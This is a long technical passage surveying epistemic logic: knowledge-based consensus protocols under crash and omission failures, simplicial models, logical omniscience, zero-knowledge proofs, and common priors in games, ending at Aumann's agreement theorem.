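The waste w is calculated from the number of agents that have crashed by the end of each round, minus the number of rounds so far. It is the highest value that the working agents could know this difference has reached by combining their information, and it is never below 0. The agents can decide after round t + 1 − w, and no other protocol lets them decide sooner with the same initial values and the same pattern of crashes.

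Suppose there are at least five agents, up to three can crash, and an agent sends nothing in the round in which it crashes:

| Crashes in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Crashes so far minus rounds so far | Waste | Agents decide after round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −1, −2, −3 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |

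The agents decide soonest when three of them crash at once, and a run without crashes is among the slowest. In the last row, the survivors' combined information after round 1 shows three crashes. No further crash is possible, so every message in round 2 arrives, and each survivor learns what the others observed. So whenever three crashes show up in round 1, all survivors know this by the end of round 2. By the induction rule, the three crashes are then common knowledge, and so is the fact that round 2 was clean. When nobody crashes, the agents have to allow for crashes that could still have happened, and chains like the one above connect the initial values until the end of round 3.

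A message that contains everything an agent has observed can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Moses gives a version of the protocol that has the same decision times but uses only on the order of n + t log n bits per message.

The bound of t + 1 rounds also depends on the requirement that some agent started with the chosen value. Moses shows that two rounds are always enough if the protocol only has to lead to 0 in at least one run and to 1 in at least one other. For example, the agents can decide 1 if t crashes show up in the first round and 0 otherwise, since after round 2 it is common knowledge which of these happened.

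In 1988 Moses and Mark Tuttle extended the analysis to omissions. Each agent can test efficiently for the necessary common knowledge if faulty agents only fail to send messages, but the test is NP-hard if they may also fail to receive them. When a message from Anna to Bob goes missing, either may be at fault, and an agent has to work out which groups of at most t agents could account for all the missing messages. Finding such a group is the same as finding a small vertex cover of a graph, a well-known hard problem. Agents that always decide at the earliest possible moment therefore need more computing power than real machines are likely to have.

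### Agreeing without deciding together

For simultaneous agreement, one protocol is at least as fast as every other in every run. No such protocol exists for eventual agreement. One protocol can let agents that start with 0 decide at once, and another can do the same for agents that start with 1, but a protocol that did both would produce disagreement. The strongest achievable goal is therefore an optimal protocol, meaning that no other correct protocol is at least as fast in every run and faster in some.

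In 2001 Halpern, Moses and Orli Waarts characterised the optimal protocols in which agents exchange all their information. They used continual common knowledge, which is stronger than ordinary common knowledge because the chains of indistinguishable points may also move to any other time in the same run.

In an optimal protocol, a working agent decides 0 exactly when it believes that:

- some agent started with 0;
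- this is continual common knowledge among the working agents that decide 1;
- it is not itself deciding 1.

The condition for deciding 1 is the same with the values exchanged. The second requirement identifies missed opportunities to decide. If it holds, then in every run that the chains reach, some agent started with 0. The agents that would decide 1 in those runs could all decide 0 instead without breaking any rule, so an agent has no reason to keep waiting.

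Continual common knowledge is hard to compute, and sending complete histories requires long messages. In *Optimal Eventual Byzantine Agreement Protocols with Omission Failures*, Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2023) therefore separate the messages agents exchange from the rule for deciding. They call a rule optimal for a given exchange if no correct rule using the same messages does better.

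If agents fail only by crashing, an agent can safely decide 0 as soon as it hears that someone started with 0. This rule is unsafe if faulty agents can omit some messages and still send others. Suppose Anna is faulty and started with 0, while everyone else started with 1. She says nothing for several rounds. Bob must eventually decide 1, since for all he knows everyone started with 1. Just before he does, Anna tells only Carol about her 0. If Carol then decides 0, she and Bob disagree.

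The knowledge-based program of Alpturer and colleagues avoids this by ignoring old news. An agent that has not yet decided does the following:

1. If it started with 0, or knows that some agent has just decided 0, it decides 0.
2. Otherwise, if it knows that no agent is deciding 0 in the present round, it decides 1.
3. Otherwise it waits.

Anna decided 0 in the first round, so her late message does not make Carol decide 0. News of a 0 counts only if it travels along a chain of agents, each deciding 0 immediately after the one before. As soon as a working agent joins the chain, everyone hears of it. The chain can stay hidden only while all the agents in it are faulty, and at most t agents are faulty. After t + 1 rounds of messages, an agent that has not heard of such a chain knows that it can decide 1.

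Every implementation of this program is correct, whatever else the agents tell each other. The program is optimal for two exchanges in which agents send little information. In the minimal exchange, agents announce only their decisions. In the basic exchange, undecided agents that started with 1 also say so in each round, and the others count these messages.

| Exchange | Bits sent in total | Decision if all start with 1 and nobody fails | Decision if all start with 1 and 10 of 20 agents never send anything |
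|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | n² | By round t + 2 | Round 12 |
| Basic | At most on the order of n²t | By round 2 | Round 12 |
| Complete histories | On the order of n⁴t² | By round 2 | Round 3 |

The last column assumes that t is 10. If agents exchange complete histories, each working agent knows after one round who the ten faulty agents are, and after two rounds this is common knowledge among the working agents. They can then safely decide 1. The original program does not use this common knowledge, so Alpturer and colleagues add two tests for common knowledge of who is faulty. The new program is optimal for complete histories and runs in polynomial time, which solved a problem open for more than twenty years.

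Complete histories may not be worth exchanging, because they never produce an earlier decision than the basic exchange when nothing fails, and in many networks nothing fails in most runs. Even the basic exchange improves on the minimal one in such runs only if all n agents start with 1, which has probability 1/2^n if all combinations of initial values are equally likely.

### Letting a computer find the earliest decision

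Proofs of this kind take a lot of work, and each way of exchanging messages needs a new one. In *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025) use the program MCK to do part of this work. In model checking, MCK tests whether a proposed rule makes agents decide as soon as they have the necessary knowledge. In synthesis, it derives the rule from the knowledge-based program.

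They modelled crashes and sending omissions. The table gives the largest cases in their reported crash-failure runs that finished within ten minutes:

| Protocol | Type of agreement | Model checking | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloodSet | Simultaneous | 6 agents, up to 1 faulty | 5 agents, up to 2 faulty |
| FloodSet with a message count | Simultaneous | 4 agents, up to 4 faulty | 4 agents, up to 2 faulty |
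| The same, with the previous count | Simultaneous | 3 agents, up to 3 faulty | – |
| Dwork and Moses | Simultaneous | 2 agents, up to 2 faulty | – |
| Minimal exchange | Eventual | – | 3 agents, up to 3 faulty |
| Basic exchange | Eventual | – | 2 agents, up to 2 faulty |

FloodSet is a textbook protocol in which agents repeatedly broadcast every value they have seen and choose the lowest after t + 1 rounds, where t is the maximum number of agents that may crash. Model checking with MCK showed that three agents, of which two may crash, can decide after two rounds instead of three. More generally, n − 1 rounds are enough for n agents if t is at least n − 1. Either no agent crashed in one of those rounds, so the remaining agents have all seen the same values, or n − 1 agents have crashed and only one is left to decide.

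If agents also count the messages they receive in each round, an agent that receives only its own message knows that it is alone and can decide at once. A count of two does not allow an earlier decision. Remembering the previous count as well makes no difference to simultaneous agreement, but it can speed up eventual agreement. Alpturer and colleagues then proved these results for any number of agents.

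Running times rise steeply with the number of agents, partly because the number of messages per round grows with the square of the number of agents. Another technique in MCK scales better. It took about two minutes to check that the protocol of Dwork and Moses reaches agreement correctly with five agents and up to four failures, but it cannot handle the knowledge conditions needed here. For now, the method is most useful for suggesting a rule that people can then prove.

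### When an agent may be wrong about its own past

A crashed agent stops, but a Byzantine agent can continue with a corrupted memory. Suppose Bob's memory records that he saw a valve open at noon. A fault could have created that record even if he saw nothing. If faults can produce any record at all, Bob can never rule out that his entire history is false. He then cannot know that any particular event has happened, only what is true throughout the system, such as the protocol.

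Knowledge in this sense is too demanding to guide Bob's actions. He can still act on what must be true, given his memory, if he is correct. This is the notion of belief already used for omissions, B_Bob φ = K_Bob (correct_Bob → φ). Bob believes that the valve was open because he knows that it was open if he is not faulty. Acting on this belief is reasonable because the specification places no requirements on faulty agents.

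Now suppose Bob reports to Alice that the valve was open. Alice cannot conclude that Bob believes it, because a faulty agent may report things it does not believe. She can conclude only that he believes it if he is correct. In 2019 Roman Kuznets, Laurent Prosperi, Ulrich Schmid and Krisztina Fruzsa introduced an operator for this, which they called hope:

H_i φ = correct_i → K_i (correct_i → φ).

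When Alice receives Bob's report, she comes to believe H_Bob φ, where φ means that the valve was open at noon. If Carol reports the same thing and at most one agent is faulty, Alice can also believe φ itself, because at least one of Bob and Carol must be correct and a correct agent's beliefs are true. In general, if at most t agents may be faulty, she needs matching reports from t + 1 agents.

A faulty agent trivially hopes everything, including contradictions. H_i (false) is therefore true exactly when agent i is faulty, so the operator can also express which agents are correct. The name is somewhat misleading, since the operator describes what someone can conclude from an agent's report without knowing whether to trust it, not what the agent wishes.

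The group operators can also be defined with hope in place of knowledge, so that eventual common knowledge becomes eventual common hope. In one version of the firing squad problem, the agents must all fire eventually but need not fire together. *A Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Solving Stabilizing Agreement* (Cignarale, Felber and Rincon Galeana, 2024) connects the fault-tolerant form of this problem with eventual common hope.

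### Global states as shapes

The chains used in these proofs are simple geometric objects, and geometry can replace much of the reasoning about individual runs. In a simplicial model, each local state is a vertex labelled with its agent's name. A global state is the shape that joins its local states, which is an edge for two agents, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. Two global states share a vertex if the agent at that vertex cannot tell them apart.

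In the three-card game, Anna has three possible local states, one for each card, and so does Bob. The six deals are the edges between them:

Anna A – Bob B – Anna C – Bob A – Anna B – Bob C – Anna A

In the Kripke structure for this game, the points were deals and the edges were the agents' uncertainties. Here the roles are reversed, so the deal (A, B) is the edge between "Anna A" and "Bob B". Anna knows whatever is true on both edges that meet at "Anna A". Common knowledge is whatever is true on every edge connected to the actual one, which here means every edge in the ring.

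*A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (2026) credits Maurice Herlihy and Nir Shavit with introducing such shapes to distributed computing, and Éric Goubault, Jérémy Ledent and Sergio Rajsbaum with connecting them to the logic of knowledge. Herlihy and Shavit used the shapes to find out which tasks agents can perform when messages may take any length of time. An agent that waits for a partner that seems slow may wait forever, because the partner may have crashed.

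Suppose Anna and Bob each start with 0 or 1. The four combinations form a square:

Anna 0 – Bob 0 – Anna 1 – Bob 1 – Anna 0

They send each other their values and then continue without waiting, so one of the two messages may come too late, but not both. Each edge of the square now becomes three edges:

Anna heard nothing – Bob heard Anna – Anna heard Bob – Bob heard nothing

The middle edge is the case where both messages arrive in time. The square has become a ring of twelve edges. Another round gives 36 edges, and the ring stays unbroken after any number of rounds.

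To solve consensus, the agents need a rule that assigns a decision to every vertex and gives both ends of each edge the same decision. On an unbroken ring, every vertex then gets the same decision. But Anna and Bob must decide 0 if both started with 0 and 1 if both started with 1, so no such rule exists.

This proof covers every number of rounds at once. Cignarale and colleagues describe the same situation as two kingdoms separated by a valley, where a dragon eats at most one of every two messengers. The kingdoms want to merge under a common name but can never reach consensus on one. But they can solve a weaker problem called stabilizing agreement, in which each kingdom may change its choice a finite number of times as long as both eventually keep the same name.

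Cignarale and colleagues prove that two conditions are sufficient for this. First, there must be an agent such that whatever it learns about the initial values eventually becomes second-level mutual knowledge (E²). Second, each agent must choose from the values that it knows everyone knows, using a fixed rule such as taking the lowest. Common knowledge is unnecessary because no agent needs to know when the process has ended.

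A second way to prove a task impossible uses formulas instead of geometry. A formula is positive if no knowledge operator in it is inside a negation. An agent learns nothing new by choosing a decision based on its local state, so any positive formula that is guaranteed to be true after the agents decide must already be true before they decide. For consensus, one such formula means that some initial value is common knowledge. This formula is false on the unbroken ring, so consensus is impossible.

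*Logical Obstruction to Set Agreement Tasks for Superset-Closed Adversaries* (Yagi and Nishimura, 2021) applies this method to set agreement, in which the agents may choose up to k different values between them. It extends a result by Nishida to a broader class of failure patterns. The proof needs only elementary induction, while the geometric proofs rely on advanced theorems of topology. But it covers only single-round protocols, because each further round changes what the agents know and requires a new formula. A geometric property such as having no gaps can stay the same through all the rounds, so topology is the stronger method at present.

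### Crashed and mistaken agents in these models

In the models above, every global state includes a vertex for every agent. To represent crashes explicitly, one can leave out the vertices of crashed agents. Suppose Anna cannot tell whether Bob has crashed. Her vertex then belongs both to a triangle with Bob and Carol and to an edge with Carol alone.

Suppose Bob knows Carol's value in the triangle. Whether Anna knows that he knows it depends on what Bob knows at the edge, where he has crashed. In one approach, a crashed agent knows everything, including contradictions. According to *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models*, the logic for this is KB4, whose possibility relations are symmetric and transitive but need not be reflexive. Hope has the same laws, because a faulty agent also hopes everything. In another approach, statements about what a crashed agent knows are neither true nor false.

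Yang (2025), in *Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators*, finds neither approach satisfactory, because it sounds absurd that a crashed agent should know contradictions, and treating statements as neither true nor false requires complicated rules and a non-classical logic. Yang instead proposes a language in which one cannot mention an agent's knowledge without also mentioning whether the agent is alive. For example, Anna knows that if Bob is alive, he knows Carol's value, but she does not know that Bob is alive and knows it. This removes the puzzle but makes formulas longer.

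False beliefs are harder to represent. An agent considers possible every global state in which it has its current local state. The actual global state is always one of these, so anything the agent knows must be true, as the truth axiom requires.

In *A Semantics for Belief in Simplicial Complexes*, Bjorndahl and Sink (2026) solve this by selecting, for each agent, some of the shapes as the only ones that agent takes seriously. Each agent needs its own selection. If Anna and Bob shared one, Bob's beliefs would be true in every state Anna took seriously, so she could never suspect him of being wrong. With separate selections, belief obeys KD45 and agents believe whatever they know.

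Bjorndahl and Sink also address another restriction of simplicial models. Two global states in which every agent has the same local state are the same shape, so the model of the card game cannot represent which side of a coin is up in a closed box. They show that every Kripke structure for knowledge and belief has an equivalent structure in which, for any two worlds, at least one agent can tell them apart. This equivalent structure can be turned into shapes.

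*Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) adds directions to a hypergraph by dividing the local states in each global state into two groups. Only agents whose local states are in the first group consider that global state possible. Suppose Anna holds A and is convinced that Bob holds C, although he holds B. The model represents her false belief by putting her local state in the first group for the deal (A, C) and in the second for the actual deal (A, B).

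van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Unbelievably Complex*, let each local state point to the combinations of local states that the agent considers possible. An agent can then disregard another that is still alive. In one of their examples, Alice has received contradictory information about how Charles will vote and no longer considers any of his possible states. Statements about her beliefs about him are then undefined, but she can still have correct beliefs about Bob. An agent might treat a suspected Byzantine partner in the same way. So far, though, simplicial models of failure have mainly dealt with crashes, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues regard a notion of belief as necessary for a realistic treatment of arbitrary faults.

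## Agents who cannot draw every conclusion

Suppose Bob has a 500-digit number N that ends in 1 and is the product of two large primes. Finding those primes would take far more computing than he can do. Let F be the claim that the smaller prime ends in 7, and suppose F is true. Bob has no idea whether it is. But N has the same factors in every possible world, so F is true in all of them, and Bob knows F by the possible-worlds definition.

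This is an instance of necessitation, which, like closure, holds whatever an agent's possibility relation is like. Fagin and colleagues call an agent that obeys both laws logically omniscient and distinguish several forms of omniscience, including:

- **Tautologies:** the agent knows every logical truth.
- **Consequences:** if the agent knows φ, and φ implies ψ, it knows ψ.
- **Conjunction:** if the agent knows φ and knows ψ, it knows φ ∧ ψ.
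- **Detachment:** if the agent knows φ and knows φ → ψ, it knows ψ. This is the closure axiom of S5.

People do not draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. One reason is limited computing power, but people also reason badly or refuse to accept what follows from their beliefs.

### When omniscience matters

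Assuming that agents draw every conclusion does not weaken impossibility proofs. If two generals who reason perfectly cannot gain common knowledge from their messages, generals who reason less well cannot gain it from the same messages either. However long agent i thinks, it can work out φ from its local state only if K_i φ holds.

This becomes a problem when an agent has to act on what it knows. Suppose a knowledge-based program requires Bob to open the left-hand door if he knows F and the right-hand door if he knows that F is false. According to S5 he can always comply, but in practice he can only guess. Public-key encryption is useful only because of this gap between knowledge in S5 and what an agent can compute. An encrypted message determines its contents, so an eavesdropper who understands the cipher "knows" the contents of every message but cannot compute them.

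### Why regrouping ordinary worlds is not enough

In 1988 Fagin and Halpern proposed that an agent may have several frames of mind, each with its own set of possible worlds. The agent believes whatever is true in every world of at least one frame. Suppose Carol believes at work that she is flying to Rome on Friday, and believes at home that her daughter's school play is on Friday. Because no single frame contains both beliefs, she never concludes that she will miss the play.

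This "local reasoning" describes Carol well, although the modeller has to decide which facts share a frame. It does not help describe Bob, because F is true at every world and therefore throughout every frame of mind he could have.

A more radical approach drops the rule for K and lists, for each agent, the sets of worlds that represent the facts it knows. Fagin and colleagues describe this approach, which comes from Richard Montague and Dana Scott. Bob still knows F if he knows that 1 = 1, because the two are true at exactly the same worlds and so correspond to the same set. Listing sentences instead of sets would let him know one without the other, but Fagin and colleagues object that such lists represent an agent's knowledge without explaining it.

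### Worlds that break the rules

Hector Levesque (1984) distinguished explicit belief from implicit belief, which includes everything that follows from what an agent believes. He modeled explicit belief with situations instead of worlds. A situation may leave a claim undecided, or make both the claim and its negation true. The agent explicitly believes what is true in every situation it considers possible.

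Fagin and colleagues, who develop a similar logic, give a practical reason for wanting one. Suppose a database lists Alice's graduation year as both 1986 and 1987. In ordinary logic this contradiction implies everything, including that a colleague earns $500,000, but in the weaker logic it does not.

Suppose Bob has stored the rules of multiplication and the digits of N as a long list of "or" statements. In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi point out that a computer can quickly check whether one explicit belief in this form leads to another, and that the check never accepts an invalid inference. However, it accepts very few valid ones. Bob can go from "rain or snow" to "rain, snow or hail", but he cannot go from p and "if p, then q" to q, because a situation where p is both true and false satisfies both premises without q. So he does not explicitly believe F, but he would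 have the same difficulty with the factors of 15. Levesque's agent still reasons perfectly, but in a weaker logic, and there is little reason to think that real agents' limits follow that logic.

Hintikka (1975) and Veikko Rantala (1982) allowed agents to consider impossible worlds, where any collection of sentences may be true. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella find this natural for someone who cannot tell whether a number is prime, and it also applies to Bob. A large prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so he can consider four worlds, one for each possible ending of the smaller factor. Three of these worlds are impossible, but he cannot tell which, so he does not know F and can give it a probability of one in four.

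It is less clear what an impossible world is like. If multiplication works normally there, anyone who looked closely enough would find the true factors. Halpern and Pucella answer that people describe worlds by a few conditions and leave the rest unspecified. An agent wondering which of k numbers are prime can start with a world for each of the 2^k combinations and delete those that a simple test rules out. The test might establish that 3 is prime but not that 2^24036583 − 1 is. With more computation, the agent can apply a better test and delete more worlds. The procedure is sensible, but the modeller must still decide which test the agent applies.

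### Awareness and algorithms

Fagin and Halpern's other proposal keeps the ordinary worlds and adds a condition. Each agent is aware of certain sentences, and it explicitly knows a sentence if it knows it in the usual sense and is also aware of it:

X_i φ ↔ K_i φ ∧ A_i φ.

If we leave F out of Bob's awareness set, he does not explicitly know it. This is the right result, but the reason is strange, because Bob may be thinking about F all day and so be aware of it in the everyday sense. F is also true in every world he considers possible, so its probability in the model is 1 rather than 1/4. Economists usually take awareness to mean having the relevant concepts, so a player who has not thought of a possible move is unaware of it. Bob is aware of F in this sense, since he understands "prime factor" and "last digit", so he counts as explicitly knowing it.

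Algorithmic knowledge replaces the unexplained awareness set with a computation. Halpern and colleagues divide an agent's local state into data and an algorithm. Given the data and a sentence φ, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent algorithmically knows φ if the output is "Yes". "No" means the agent does not know φ, and "?" means the agent cannot work out whether it knows φ.

The algorithm has to be part of the local state. Otherwise Bob could always answer correctly about F, because either a program that always outputs "Yes" or one that always outputs "No" must be right, even though he would not know which to use.

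An algorithm is sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always right, and complete if it never answers "?". Soundness alone is a weak requirement, since an algorithm that always answers "?" is sound. If the algorithm is sound and we define an agent as aware of φ when the answer is "Yes" or "No", the formula for explicit knowledge above holds again. If the algorithm is also complete, algorithmic knowledge is the same as K.

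Bob's algorithm returns "?" for F, while the algorithm of someone who has the two primes returns "Yes". A blackjack player can likewise improve by counting cards, which gives better data, or by learning a better strategy, which is a better algorithm.

Tests for algorithmic knowledge can also turn a knowledge-based program into one that a computer can run. Halpern and colleagues think designers often have such tests in mind. For example, a sender normally repeats its message until it receives an acknowledgement, even if a message from a third agent already implies that the receiver has the original.

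Unless the modeller adds restrictions, the proposals keep these forms of closure:

| Proposal | Tautologies | Consequences | Conjunction | Detachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local reasoning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Listed sets of worlds | No | Only logically equivalent facts | No | No |
| Levesque's explicit belief | No | Only in the weaker logic | Yes | No |
| Impossible worlds, awareness or algorithms | No | No | No | No |

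Restrictions can restore some closure. For example, an agent that explicitly knows φ and φ → ψ also explicitly knows ψ if it is aware of ψ. Without restrictions, the approaches in the last row can represent an agent that knows any chosen finite list of sentences, provided that the agent need not consider any ordinary world possible. This flexibility makes them easy to fit to an example, but any explanation of what the agent knows must then come from how the modeller arrived at the impossible worlds, the awareness set or the algorithm.

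Halpern and Pucella object that algorithmic knowledge requires a specific algorithm. An awareness set is simpler if Alice wonders whether Eve has decrypted a message and does not care how.

Another difficulty is that Bob can algorithmically know an answer that he can check but could not find. If someone suggests the right prime p to him, he can divide N by it and confirm that it is a factor. An algorithm that does this division returns "Yes" for "p divides N", so Bob algorithmically knows that p divides N, even if nobody has suggested p and he could never have found it.

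### What a zero-knowledge proof teaches

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced proofs in which one agent, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In *Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Knowledge*, Tompa imagines an associate who wants to convince you that they know the factors of a 500-digit number while keeping the factors secret.

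Wang (2020), in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, works through an example with two networks that are the same apart from the labels on their nodes. Alice knows a relabelling that turns the first into the second, but Bob cannot find one. They repeat the following round:

1. Alice relabels the second network at random and sends Bob the result, H.
2. Bob tosses a coin to choose one of the original networks and asks how it matches H.
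3. Alice shows him, and he checks her answer.

If the two networks were really different, H could match at most one of them, so Alice would fail at least half the time. Her chance of getting through 20 rounds would be less than one in a million.

Bob still learns nothing about her secret relabelling. He could have produced an equally convincing record alone, by choosing a network and then relabelling it at random to get H. If he picks his questions in a more devious way, he can still produce such a record by guessing each question in advance and restarting the round whenever he guesses wrong.

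The operator K cannot describe what Bob has gained. He can see both networks, so every fact about how they match is true at every world he considers possible. By K's definition of knowledge, he already knew that they match, and he would learn nothing about them even if Alice revealed her secret.

Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, therefore used what they called practical knowledge, which is roughly what an agent can establish in polynomial time with a negligible chance of error. They showed that a zero-knowledge proof gives the verifier no practical knowledge of any fact except the one proved and what it could already have derived from that fact. The same holds for knowledge of how to compute something, such as the factors of a number. So if Alice uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince Bob that she can factor N, he is no closer to finding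 out whether F is true.

They left open whether some formula about knowledge holds for zero-knowledge proofs and no others. Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009) found one in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*. They count a verifier as knowing a fact about the initial state if it can produce a witness for that fact, such as a factor or a relabelling. This avoids the difficulty about p, because being able to check a witness does not count as knowing the fact. Their condition is that if the verifier will be able to produce a witness with probability λ at some point in the conversation, it can produce one beforehand with probability at least λ − ε, where ε is negligible.

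One half of the proof is short. Before the conversation, the verifier generates an imitation record and applies to it whatever method it would have used on the real one. If the method worked noticeably less often on the imitation, it could be used to tell imitation records from real ones, which no efficient method can do in a zero-knowledge proof. The condition refers only to the initial state because Bob does learn which messages Alice sent.

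These definitions treat any polynomial-time computation as something the verifier could have done anyway. Pass (2006), in *A precise computational approach to knowledge*, proposes a stricter standard based on the computation the verifier actually performs. If Bob spends a second talking to Alice but would need a day to imitate the conversation, she may have saved him a day's work. The original definition ignores this saving.

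### When the agent does make the deduction

With enough computing power, Bob could find out whether F is true. Philosophers who argue about closure usually discuss people who have already made the deduction. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly (2026) states the disputed principle roughly this way: if you know P, and believe Q because P implies it, then you know Q. This principle does not apply to someone who has not noticed that P implies Q, so a philosopher can accept it and still deny that anyone is logically omniscient.

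Most philosophers treat the principle as the default position. Fred Dretske challenged it in 1970 with the case of a zoo visitor who sees a zebra and deduces that it is not a mule painted with stripes. According to Dretske, she knows that it is a zebra but doesn't know that it isn't a painted mule, because she has no evidence against the disguise.

Robert Nozick's 1981 theory gives the same result. Roughly, a person knows a claim only if she would not believe it if it were false. If the animal were not a zebra, it would probably be an antelope or a giraffe, and the visitor would notice. But if it were a painted mule, she would still believe that it wasn't one. Defenders of closure reply that it sounds absurd to say "she knows it's a zebra, but she doesn't know it isn't a painted mule".

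None of the remedies for Bob's problem would help the visitor, because she has already thought of the painted mule and the deduction takes her no time.

The two problems do overlap when a conclusion has many premises. Suppose someone is 99.9 per cent certain of each of 1,000 independent claims. The probability that all of them are true is about 37 per cent. Even if this person knows each claim, it is doubtful that they know the conjunction, however well they reason. Closure under conjunction also fails for Carol, but in her case because she never puts the two facts together.

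Anyone who wants to represent Bob's ignorance of F has to give up the idea that knowledge is truth throughout one fixed set of ordinary worlds, and so do Dretske and Nozick. On Nozick's theory, the worlds that matter change with the claim, whereas in an interpreted system they are the same for every claim. If some run contains a painted mule that looks just like a zebra to the visitor, she knows neither that the animal is a zebra nor that it isn't a painted mule. If in every run only zebras look like zebras to her, she knows both.

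## Games of incomplete information: what players believe about the situation and each other

Game theorists usually assume that players draw every conclusion their information allows. Such players can still lack information, and they also have to estimate what other players will do with their own information.

A game consists of players, strategies and payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do, and a payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. A player who is unsure of the outcome maximises the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

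Suppose Alice and Bob can each invest in a joint venture. If conditions are good, the payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first:

| | Bob invests | Bob stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| Alice stays out | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

If it is common knowledge that conditions are good, there is one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does. Alice breaks even on investing if she believes Bob will invest with probability 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0. If conditions are bad, anyone who invests loses 3, whatever the other does.

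### Harsanyi's types

A game has incomplete information when some players are unsure of the payoffs or of each other's beliefs. Uncertainty about earlier moves is called imperfect information. Suppose conditions are good with probability 0.9, and only Alice can see whether they are good. If they are, she sends Bob one message, which gets lost with probability 0.01, and Bob does not reply.

Whether Alice should invest depends on what Bob believes about the conditions and about her, including what he believes she believes about him, and so on. John Harsanyi showed in 1967 how to avoid writing out this endless list by giving each player a set of types. A type specifies the player's private information and their beliefs about the other players' types.

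| World | Conditions | Alice's type | Bob's type | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | Bad | Bad news | No message | 0.1 |
| w₁ | Good | Good news | No message | 0.009 |
| w₂ | Good | Good news | Message | 0.891 |

The last column is a common prior, a single distribution from which both players derive their beliefs. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, calculates a player's belief in an event by dividing the probability that the player's type and the event occur together by the probability of the type. If Alice has good news, she therefore gives probability 0.891/0.9 = 0.99 to Bob's having the message. If Bob has no message, he gives probability 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92, to bad conditions. The same table also determines beliefs about beliefs. For example, if Bob has the message, he knows that Alice is 99 per cent confident that he has it.

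A strategy now assigns an action to every type. In one equilibrium, Alice invests if she has good news and Bob invests if he has the message. Alice then expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.96 from investing, and Bob is certain to get 1. Without the message, Bob would expect a loss from investing, so he doesn't invest.

### Knowledge with probabilities

A type space is a Kripke structure with probabilities added. Alice cannot tell w₁ from w₂ because her type is the same in both, and Bob cannot tell w₀ from w₁. Fagin and Halpern's *Reasoning about knowledge and probability* (1994) presents a logic for such structures. In each world, every agent has a possibility relation and a probability distribution. A formula can add multiples of an agent's probabilities and compare the total with a number (Pacuit and Sack, *Reasoning with Probabilities*). For example, "Alice thinks rain at least twice as likely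 as snow" is written P_Alice(rain) − 2P_Alice(snow) ≥ 0.

If an agent gives positive probability only to worlds it considers possible, it gives probability 1 to whatever it knows. It can also give probability 1 to something it does not know. For example, a spinner that may stop anywhere on a circle has probability 1 of missing any particular point, but nobody knows in advance that it will miss that point. In a type space, an agent also knows its own probabilities, because they are the same in all the worlds it cannot tell apart.

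It is not always obvious which worlds the probabilities should range over. *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries* (Halpern and Tuttle, 1993) considers a fair coin that has already landed, which Bob has seen and Alice has not. If the sample space contains both worlds that Alice considers possible, the probability of heads is 1/2. If it contains only the actual world, the probability is 0 or 1, and she does not know which.

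Halpern and Tuttle relate the choice of sample space to betting. If neither Alice nor Carol has seen the coin, Alice can accept an even bet from Carol as fair. She cannot assume that a bet from Bob is fair, because he has seen the coin and can choose to offer only bets he will win. Against an opponent, the appropriate sample space contains the worlds that remain possible given what both parties know.

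Some facts may have no probability. If nobody can say how likely good conditions are, the joint venture has no single distribution over its three worlds, although the message still arrives with probability 0.99 if conditions are good. Halpern and Tuttle treat such a fact as an adversary's choice and use a separate probability space for each choice. By contrast, game theorists who assume a common prior give every fact a probability.

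### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann's 1976 theorem shows how strong the assumption of a common prior is. If Alice and Bob have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that Alice assigns probability q_A to an event E and Bob assigns it q_B, then q_A = q_B, even if they reached these probabilities from entirely different evidence.

To prove it, let M be the set of all worlds that the agents' lines of uncertainty connect to the actual one, and let P be the prior.

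1. M consists of whole cells of Alice's partition, because her lines connect all the worlds in a cell.
2. Since her probability for E is common knowledge, it is q_A in every one of those cells. Adding them up gives P(E and M) = q_A P(M).
3. The same reasoning for Bob gives P(E and M) = q_B P(M).
4. If P(M) is above 0, dividing by it gives q_A = q_B.

The definition of a common prior in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) includes the condition in step 4. Common certainty, which requires probability 1 rather than knowledge at each level, is not always enough for agreement. In *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) give an example with four worlds, a, b, c and d, in which both agents initially give d probability 1. The actual world is b. Alice learns that it is b or c and becomes certain of b, while Bob learns that it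 is a, b or c and becomes certain of c. They are then commonly certain that they disagree about b. This can happen because the prior gave probability 0 to what they learned, so it does not constrain their later beliefs. Their disagreement is not common knowledge, because Bob's information does not rule out a, where Alice would agree with him that b has probability 0.

Yang and Brandenburger prove a version of the theorem for common certainty. It requires the agents to have the same probabilities only where they have the same information, rather than a common prior over all the worlds. Each agent must also be certain of their own probabilities, and anything they are certain of must count as part of their information.

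### Reaching agreement by exchanging numbers

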